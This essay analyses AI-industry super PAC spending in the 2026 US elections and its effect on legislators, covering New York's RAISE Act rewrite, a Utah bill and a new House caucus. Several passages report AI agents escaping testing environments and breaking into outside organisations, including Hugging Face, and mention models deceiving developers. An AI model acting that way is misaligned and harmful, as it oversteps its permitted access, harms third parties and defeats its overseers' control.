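Soon after the March primaries, The Texas Tribune reported that most of the AI super PACs' advertisements did not explicitly mention AI. A news report carried by ArcaMax also found that both networks had largely avoided the subject. Readers can watch many of the advertisements in *AI Super PACs* (2026), an online library run by Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry. The library can't include every digital advertisement.

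The political networks funded by the AI industry and AI safety donors bought the advertisements that their consultants thought would win votes, as crypto and pro-Israel groups had done before them. Brad Carson of Public First told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". The networks' choice of subjects is less surprising when compared with other campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that 55 percent of broadcast advertisements in congressional races mentioned Trump. Immigration and policing were the leading subjects in Senate races.

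A few advertisements did discuss AI, and most of those were meant to influence policy rather than elect someone. Public First Action's first advertisement, in Tennessee, supported two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, one on children's safety online and one on AI. In February, the group warned voters in northern New Jersey that Congress could leave them exposed to harm from AI, the New York Times reported in *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (2026). In August, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin to promote data centres. The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, however, ran an advertisement for a candidate, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, who lost. It praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

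### What a legislator could learn from the campaign

A legislator with no settled view on AI would learn little from the campaign advertisements about what voters want on the issue. The advertisements reflect what consultants expected to move voters, and the consultants mostly chose subjects other than AI.

The results are hard to interpret for the same reason. If 5,000 Democrats in Manhattan turned against Bores because of Palantir's work for the immigration agency, they weren't voting against AI safety laws, and a legislator in another state who reads the result as a warning about such laws has learned something false. Someone who reads Graham's defeat as proof that voters want strict rules for frontier models makes the opposite mistake.

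Opinion polls are better evidence of what voters think. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March in which 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A legislator could reasonably infer that most voters are worried about AI and few will choose a candidate because of it. That leaves legislators plenty of room to follow the technical evidence, though they might not feel free to do so after seeing $8.2 million spent against one state legislator.

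Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres between January and early September, according to an analysis of AdImpact data in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), but AdImpact ranked data centres only 43rd among 78 subjects of political advertising. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

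Legislators can be confident that voters dislike data centres, and many will now want to know how much power and water the buildings use. Those are technical questions, but they have little to do with overseeing frontier AI. A member could become an expert on electricity prices and still not know whether a developer's test for dangerous abilities is any good. Data centres might also take up the time of the one aide who covers AI.

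Neither network used its candidate advertisements to present researchers' arguments about testing or incident reports, and a thirty-second advertisement is too short to explain them well. The news coverage was probably more useful. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and reporters who covered the race had to explain what the New York law does. Most of the coverage was about money, but a legislator who followed it could have learned the outline of the dispute over state and federal rules.

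### How the networks choose candidates

Both networks ask candidates to complete a questionnaire. Leading the Future also reviews candidates' public statements and records to find the "most pro-innovation" candidates, its spokesman Jesse Hunt told NBC News. Its main stated aim is to elect candidates from both parties who support a single national AI policy. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the network endorsed three House Democrats in May, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation. A candidate's position on preemption seems to matter more to Leading the Future than whether they want any regulation.

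Public First covers more subjects in its questionnaire, but it too asks candidates for their positions. Carson says the network wants leaders "who've done the thinking" on AI's effects. Judging by their public statements, neither network tests whether candidates understand how developers train or evaluate models.

Technical competence might still help a candidate indirectly, since someone who understands AI can answer a questionnaire more persuasively. New York is the only large case where competence might have mattered, and the evidence there is inconclusive. Public First spent more on Bores, a former data scientist, than on anyone else, but he had also written the kind of law it supports. Leading the Future attacked him because of that law, and presumably would have done so regardless of his training.

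A Democratic primary in Dallas shows how little public evidence there can be of a candidate's competence on AI. Public First spent nearly $150,000 on Colin Allred, who was running against Representative Julie Johnson. Allred said that Congress needs members who "understand the technology", and his website had an AI chatbot in the form of his puppy. Johnson said the chatbot was spreading misinformation and raised doubts about how Allred would approach AI in Congress. Neither running a chatbot nor criticising one shows that a candidate could judge a safety plan.

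### Who won with the networks' help

The table lists some of the candidates whose backgrounds are on record, using reports by The Texas Tribune, NBC News, Fox News and Axios. Most of the spending figures cover only part of the campaign.

| Candidate | Network that helped | Reported spending | Background | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R), Texas | Leading the Future | $747,000 | Lawyer, formerly for Elon Musk's super PAC | Won |
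| Jessica Steinmann (R), Texas | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Former Justice Department official | Won |
| Jim Kingston (R), Georgia | Leading the Future | Part of $1.1 million for two candidates | Insurance executive, son of a former House member | Won |
| Melissa Bean (D), Illinois | Leading the Future | Over $1 million | Former House member | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (D), North Carolina | Public First | $1.6 million | House member on an AI task force | Won |
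| Alex Mealer (R), Texas | Public First | $234,000 | Army veteran | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R), Texas | Public First | $480,000 | Air Force veteran | Won |
| Alex Bores (D), New York | Public First | $13–15 million | State legislator, former data scientist | Lost |

Most of the winners have backgrounds that are already common in Congress. Bores is the only one whose listed career was technical, and Foushee is the only one with an official role on AI. There is no evidence here that either network is filling Congress with people who know more about AI than the candidates they beat. But short biographies can leave out relevant knowledge, and an insurance executive, for example, may know a good deal about measuring risk.

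The selection effect is most plausible where a race was close and the candidates differed in experience. Foushee led by just over 1,000 votes after the March primary, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). With a margin that small, $1.6 million of advertising could have saved her seat and kept whatever she had learned on the task force in Congress. The advertising may also have lost her votes, since her opponent, Nida Allam, attacked her for having an AI-linked group's support. Foushee's case and Bores's suggest opposite effects, which is roughly what one would expect if the networks choose candidates for their positions and any expertise is incidental.

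It's too early to say how much influence the new members will have. The House fills its committees when a new Congress meets in January, and super PACs don't make those assignments, so Gober could spend years on a committee that doesn't handle AI bills. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the networks were trying to elect "kindred spirits", but that first-term members may have little influence. He thought the effect on policy would depend on which party held the majority and which committees the newcomers joined.

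Direct contributions follow power much more closely than super PAC spending does. Citation Needed's *Elections* reports that donors linked to AI companies gave $108,887 to support the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,300 to support the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The AI super PACs spent nothing in either man's race. This fits older research on hard money, which found that donors favoured legislators who controlled committee seats. The sums are tiny compared with those in New York, but Johnson and Jeffries have far more say than any first-term member over who will work on an AI law.

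### Win rates in safe seats

By the end of June, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries had won, according to CNBC. Public First's candidates in completed primaries had all won except Bores. These records may be less impressive than they look, because Fairshake built a similar one partly by choosing easy races.

Suppose each of the 26 candidates had a 90 percent chance of winning without any help, and that the money made no difference. Leading the Future would still have had about a 25 percent chance of winning at least 25 of the races. If each candidate had started with a 95 percent chance, that would rise to about 62 percent. (Both figures assume that one race's result doesn't affect another's.)

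A high win rate can also make real influence hard to detect. Suppose a network supports 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and four who each have an even chance. On average, it would win 21 of the 24 races even if its money had no effect. If its advertising raised the four candidates' chances from 50 to 60 percent, a large effect, the average would rise to 21.4. That difference is too small to detect in the results of one election.

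White's tracker marks a network's goal as achieved if a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. By that standard, New York was a success for Leading the Future, even though Lasher had co-sponsored the law that made Bores a target.

A primary win didn't always lead to a seat in Congress, either. Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, won her primary in March but lost in November. Another group, which wanted stronger AI rules, had spent $612,000 against her. After the March primaries, Axios had described wins by Buckhout, Gober and Steinmann as "all but guaranteeing" three new friends for OpenAI in Congress.

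A better argument for the networks' influence is that many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in competitive primaries for seats that were safe in November. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on Gober's behalf, which could easily have mattered in a race between candidates few voters had heard of. But Trump had endorsed Steinmann and at least two of the network's other choices, and his endorsement helps a candidate a great deal in a Republican primary. To separate the effect of the advertising from that of the endorsement, researchers would need polls from before the advertising began, or a set of similar primaries in which Trump's candidate had no help from a super PAC.

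## What legislators did: cases from New York, Utah and Washington

What legislators did with their own bills is better evidence of deterrence than election results, because legislators can draw different lessons from the same race. If they feared the AI networks' money, we would expect them to have dropped or softened bills and avoided the subject. If the fight over the money made AI more prominent, we would expect them to have taken it up more often. Legislators in New York, Utah and Washington did some of each, but in every case something other than election money also encouraged what they did.

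### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future later attacked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced most of the text with wording from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The table compares the bill that passed in June, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), with the amended version, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which takes effect in January 2027.

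| Provision | Bill as passed | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or copied from such a model for more than $5 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
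| Safety plan | Protections and a detailed testing procedure, with test records that would let outsiders repeat the tests | A detailed account of how the developer handles ten subjects, such as risk thresholds and outside assessment |
| Release of models | Banned if a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, and events such as theft of a model or failed controls that show an increased risk of it | Mostly events that have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
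| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important technical change may be to the definition of an incident. The bill legislators passed would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law counts the theft as an incident only if it results in death or injury.

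The change would also affect cases like one from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The bill that legislators passed would probably have covered this, because it included cases where a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if that showed an increased risk. Under the final law, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report because nobody was hurt, unless the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

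Some changes strengthened the bill. Every three months, large developers must now send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and can write further rules. From 2028, the office must also send an annual report to legislative leaders and the senior members of two technology committees, with anonymised totals of incidents and suggested changes to the law. The bill that passed did not require this report, so in this respect the final law does more to inform legislators. But the report will cover fewer incidents because the final law defines them more narrowly.

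Even specialists found the changes hard to follow. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists an annual audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions that the amendments removed. The bill the legislature originally passed contained neither, so an aide who relied on the comparison would have been wrong about what Hochul removed.

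### Who wanted the changes

Technology trade groups were asking Hochul for a veto within a week of the legislature's adjournment, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025). That was two months before Leading the Future existed. WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists objected most to the ban on releasing unsafe models, which they called vague. After California's governor signed SB 53 in late September, the lobbyists could propose it as a substitute. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, argued that copying SB 53 would create a national standard in practice.

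Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported on November 12 that the lobbying had intensified that autumn. On November 17, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) responded to the news that Leading the Future had chosen Bores as its first target. On December 9, Hochul sent legislators a proposal that replaced their whole bill with something close to California's law. The network's first advertisement against Bores appeared the same week, according to the journalist David Dayen.

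The attack on Bores therefore came before the rewrite and could have caused it. But Hochul wasn't the target, and Bores and Gounardes, the two legislators with the most reason to be frightened, did not give in. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace its text. Bores and Gounardes still got back the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days, and a duty to report incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred.

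They also argued over single words. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that developers must now explain in detail how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them. The sponsors lost the test based on computing costs, which they had preferred because an AI company can raise billions from investors while earning very little. Legislators who were avoiding the subject would be unlikely to pursue such disputes about how the law would work in practice.

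Hochul had other reasons to want changes. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". President Trump was also about to sign an executive order against state AI laws, and Hochul acknowledged that the order was part of her thinking.

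Some of the money in New York went directly to Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026. Dayen reports that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, held fundraisers for her, although the bill's supporters held one too. San Francisco Public Press reports that Leading the Future also donated to her campaign. If so, the older research on hard money may fit this case better than theories about attack advertising. However, sources for Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the original bill's wording. Hochul would have had no reason to go further if she were simply doing what donors wanted.

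Lobbying and California's existing law probably explain most of the rewrite. The threat to Bores may have shown Hochul how much the industry cared, but she had been hearing from its lobbyists for months.

Bores has argued that the spending drew more attention to AI. In *Alex Bores* (2026), an essay for *The Nation* published a week before the primary, he called it "a credential", though he had good reason to present it that way while facing millions of dollars of attack advertising. He also wrote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. This is the most direct claim of deterrence in any of these cases, but Bores didn't name the leaders or the candidates. He predicted that his defeat would have a chilling effect on every legislature in the country, but after he lost, legislators elsewhere mostly continued their work on AI.

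### Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah

In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives with a background in technology, sponsored a frontier AI bill modelled on the laws in New York and California. The White House sent Utah's legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Levy, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, 2026). The bill then died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarises a Politico article, says that Fiefia abandoned it under pressure from the industry and the White House.

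Leading the Future endorsed its first candidates for state legislatures in April, after Utah's legislative session had ended, so its support for Fiefia's opponent can't be why the bill failed. Fear of such spending could have played a part, since the network had announced its plans the previous August. But Fiefia knew about those plans and still introduced the bill. That September, *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) quoted him and a Vermont Democrat saying that America would not win on AI "by steamrolling statehouses".

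The White House also had a kind of influence that a super PAC lacks. Attack ads make a bill riskier to pursue. But if Republican senators won't defy a Republican president, the bill can't pass, and its sponsor has little to gain from pursuing it even if the risk of an attack is small. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for the bill, told Axios in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* that the memo had caused enough confusion "to doom it".

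Republicans in other states also cited the White House. The speaker of Florida's House refused to bring up an AI bill that the governor supported, and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Others resisted, and 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to complain about the pressure on Utah.

Fiefia then ran for the state Senate against Dan McCay, a Republican incumbent whom Leading the Future supported. Fiefia criticised the AI super PACs during the campaign and won the June primary easily. He plans to revive his proposal, and told Axios that he would stay focused on the same issues in the Senate.

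It's less clear that AI was the reason he won. An observer quoted in KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* credited a strong challenger who raised money, spent it well and worked hard. McCay blamed voters' anger about petrol and food prices, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). Two other prominent Republican legislators lost the same night, including the president of the state Senate. In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), a political scientist said the Senate president's race would have been uncompetitive without a dispute over a proposed data centre.

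Fiefia's victory is good evidence that a Republican can defy both the White House and Leading the Future and still win a primary, but weak evidence that defying them wins votes. The first point may be enough to make other legislators take the threat of their opposition less seriously.

### AI bills in other states

The number of state AI bills does not appear to have fallen, which suggests that the networks did not frighten legislators in general. MultiState, a government affairs firm, had counted nearly 1,100 bills in 2025 by late September, according to Jenkins. There is no matching total for 2026, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy in June that legislators, including Republicans, had already introduced more than in the previous year.

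A rising count doesn't rule out deterrence, because the number of bills was already growing quickly. State legislatures considered only about 150 AI bills in total from 2019 to 2022. For example, if legislators would have introduced 1,500 bills in 2026 without the threat but introduced only 1,200 because of it, the total would still have risen.

The content of the bills also gives mixed evidence. Levy reports that legislators had moved away from broad laws, which governors had often blocked, towards narrower ones such as limits on how chatbots interact with children. Illinois legislators instead added a requirement for independent audits to rules like those in California and New York, and passed the bill almost unanimously. Illinois was one of the four states where Leading the Future had said it would start work. But the network supported New York's final law, so legislators may not have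 expected it to attack them for passing a similar one.

PYMNTS reports that federal threats and the prospect of well-funded challengers seemed able to stop state action in late 2025, but that this reversed in 2026. The Justice Department had not brought the lawsuits that Trump's order threatened, and polls had turned against the industry. Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, said lawmakers became more attracted to the issue as the polling got more negative. Because he represents the industry, this is more convincing from him than it would be from a campaigner for regulation.

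PYMNTS also reports that groups favouring tougher rules, some with support connected to Anthropic, can now afford a permanent presence in state capitals. That presence may change whom legislators hear from more than election spending does. But it is ordinary lobbying, so the groups will probably give most of their help to legislators who are already their allies.

### How AI becomes partisan

The bipartisan interest in these bills may not last. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four cases of AI lawmaking. About 65 percent of the legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. But two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building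 up the government's own AI expertise. Only about 2 percent of invited offices took part, so these figures are rough.

The survey also asked which of seven kinds of sources legislators should listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. But both parties, on average, ranked academic researchers second on AI's ethical and social effects and third on security and economic competition.

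In Colorado in 2021, business groups testified against a bill on insurers' use of AI, and civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. No academics appeared, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and Republicans split. Jacobson and colleagues think academics can help prevent votes from dividing along party lines. Two laws are too few to establish that, especially since one regulated private insurers and the other mainly police and schools. But if Jacobson and colleagues are right, hearings in which each AI network supplies its own experts would tend to divide legislators by party.

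Legislators can also learn something useful from a source with an obvious interest. In 2019, Idaho required public access to the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial. The bail industry's trade group, whose members stood to lose business to such software, helped draft the bill and argued that nobody could see how the software reached its scores. The argument was self-serving, but the technical problem was real. The bill passed unanimously after its sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias.

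Jacobson and colleagues conclude that cooperation became harder as lobbyists grew more coordinated and bills became stricter. The laws they studied predate both AI networks, so the networks can't have started the trend, though they may have accelerated it.

### Congress before the election

Congress passed no law on frontier AI before the election. In 2025 it rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and an attempt to preempt those laws through a defence bill also failed. In June 2026, leading members of both parties criticised a bipartisan draft in the House. By late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all': Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the most Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

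Legislators might behave this way out of fear, or because Congress rarely agrees on anything. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen recalled in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) that interest in regulation lasted about six months after ChatGPT's release. That interest faded well before the AI networks existed.

Some members of Congress pressed the issue during the campaign. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced an appeal to House leaders in mid-September. Deseret News' *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026) reports that Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked congressional leaders that week for prompt hearings with AI executives to inform lawmakers. His request is a small sign of technical learning, though AI executives are not neutral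 sources.

Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC in July that he had seen more AI bills and more discussion as people worried about powerful new models such as Claude Fable. He runs one of the two networks, so readers might have expected him to credit the spending instead.

### The new caucus

On November 19, sixteen days after the election, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Seven of the 26 other founding members are Republicans, three of them from Utah. Valerie Foushee, whom Public First helped re-elect, and Ritchie Torres, whom Leading the Future endorsed, both joined, so support from either network evidently doesn't keep members away.

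The House has had an AI caucus since 2017, mainly to educate members about the technology in general. The new caucus will also endorse bills and try to shape the House's agenda. In Representative George Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the founders promised to bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff after serious AI incidents. They also promised to connect offices with outside experts and to involve members who don't sit on the relevant committees.

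That is the clearest plan for technical learning in any of these cases, but so far it is only a plan. Joining a caucus takes very little effort. Caucuses have no staff of their own, so the work will fall on aides who already cover too many subjects. The quality of the briefings will also depend on who gives them. If a developer explains its own incident and no independent expert has seen the records, members may learn only what the developer wants to tell them.

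The founders said they acted mainly because of AI incidents. They cited the break-in at Hugging Face and three cases in which Anthropic's models had left their testing environments and gained access to outside organisations. They also pointed to polls in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue. They didn't mention election spending. But the break-in happened in July and the caucus appeared in November, so the incidents alone don't explain the timing. Members may have waited until the super PACs could no longer hurt them that year, or they may just have been busy campaigning.

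No legislator in these cases has said publicly that election money changed whom they met or what they studied, and they would have little reason to admit it. The closest remark is from Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the industry, who said in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that AI had become a major campaign issue and that senators were "beginning to wake up". This supports the idea that the campaign drew attention to AI, but it doesn't show how much of that attention was due to super PACs rather than voters and candidates.

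### Investigations planned for 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, 2027, which will let them issue subpoenas. Legislators could learn more about frontier AI from a subpoena than from a briefing, because a committee could demand a developer's test results instead of the developer's summary.

Members may use the power to investigate other subjects. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about what they intend to investigate. The entries for November 23 all concern the chipmaker Nvidia, mainly whether it complied with export controls and what part the Trump administration played in reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Those are proper subjects for oversight, but a committee could settle them without learning how AI models are tested. Such an investigation would also occupy staff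 who might otherwise study AI developers.

### Other reasons for legislators to act

The investigations follow from the change of majority, which AI money probably did little to cause. The speakers in Hendrix's discussion attributed the election result mainly to the cost of living and opposition to Trump. Leading the Future and the crypto committees had also spent heavily on Republicans who lost.

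Anger over data centres and fear of losing jobs could explain much of the new interest in AI, both in the states and in Congress. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that politicians of every kind now say they are against AI, but that it is unclear what they will do about it.

Hochul's rewrite came seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face and almost a year before the midterm elections, so neither can explain it. The caucus, by contrast, came shortly after the incidents, the polls and the election, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

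Researchers could learn more by checking whether sponsorship of frontier AI bills fell more after August 2025 in the four states where Leading the Future planned to start than in other states. The network presumably chose states where legislators were already active, but the comparison would still improve on these cases, which journalists covered because somebody fought back. A legislator who read about the threat to Bores and quietly decided not to draft a bill would not appear in them.
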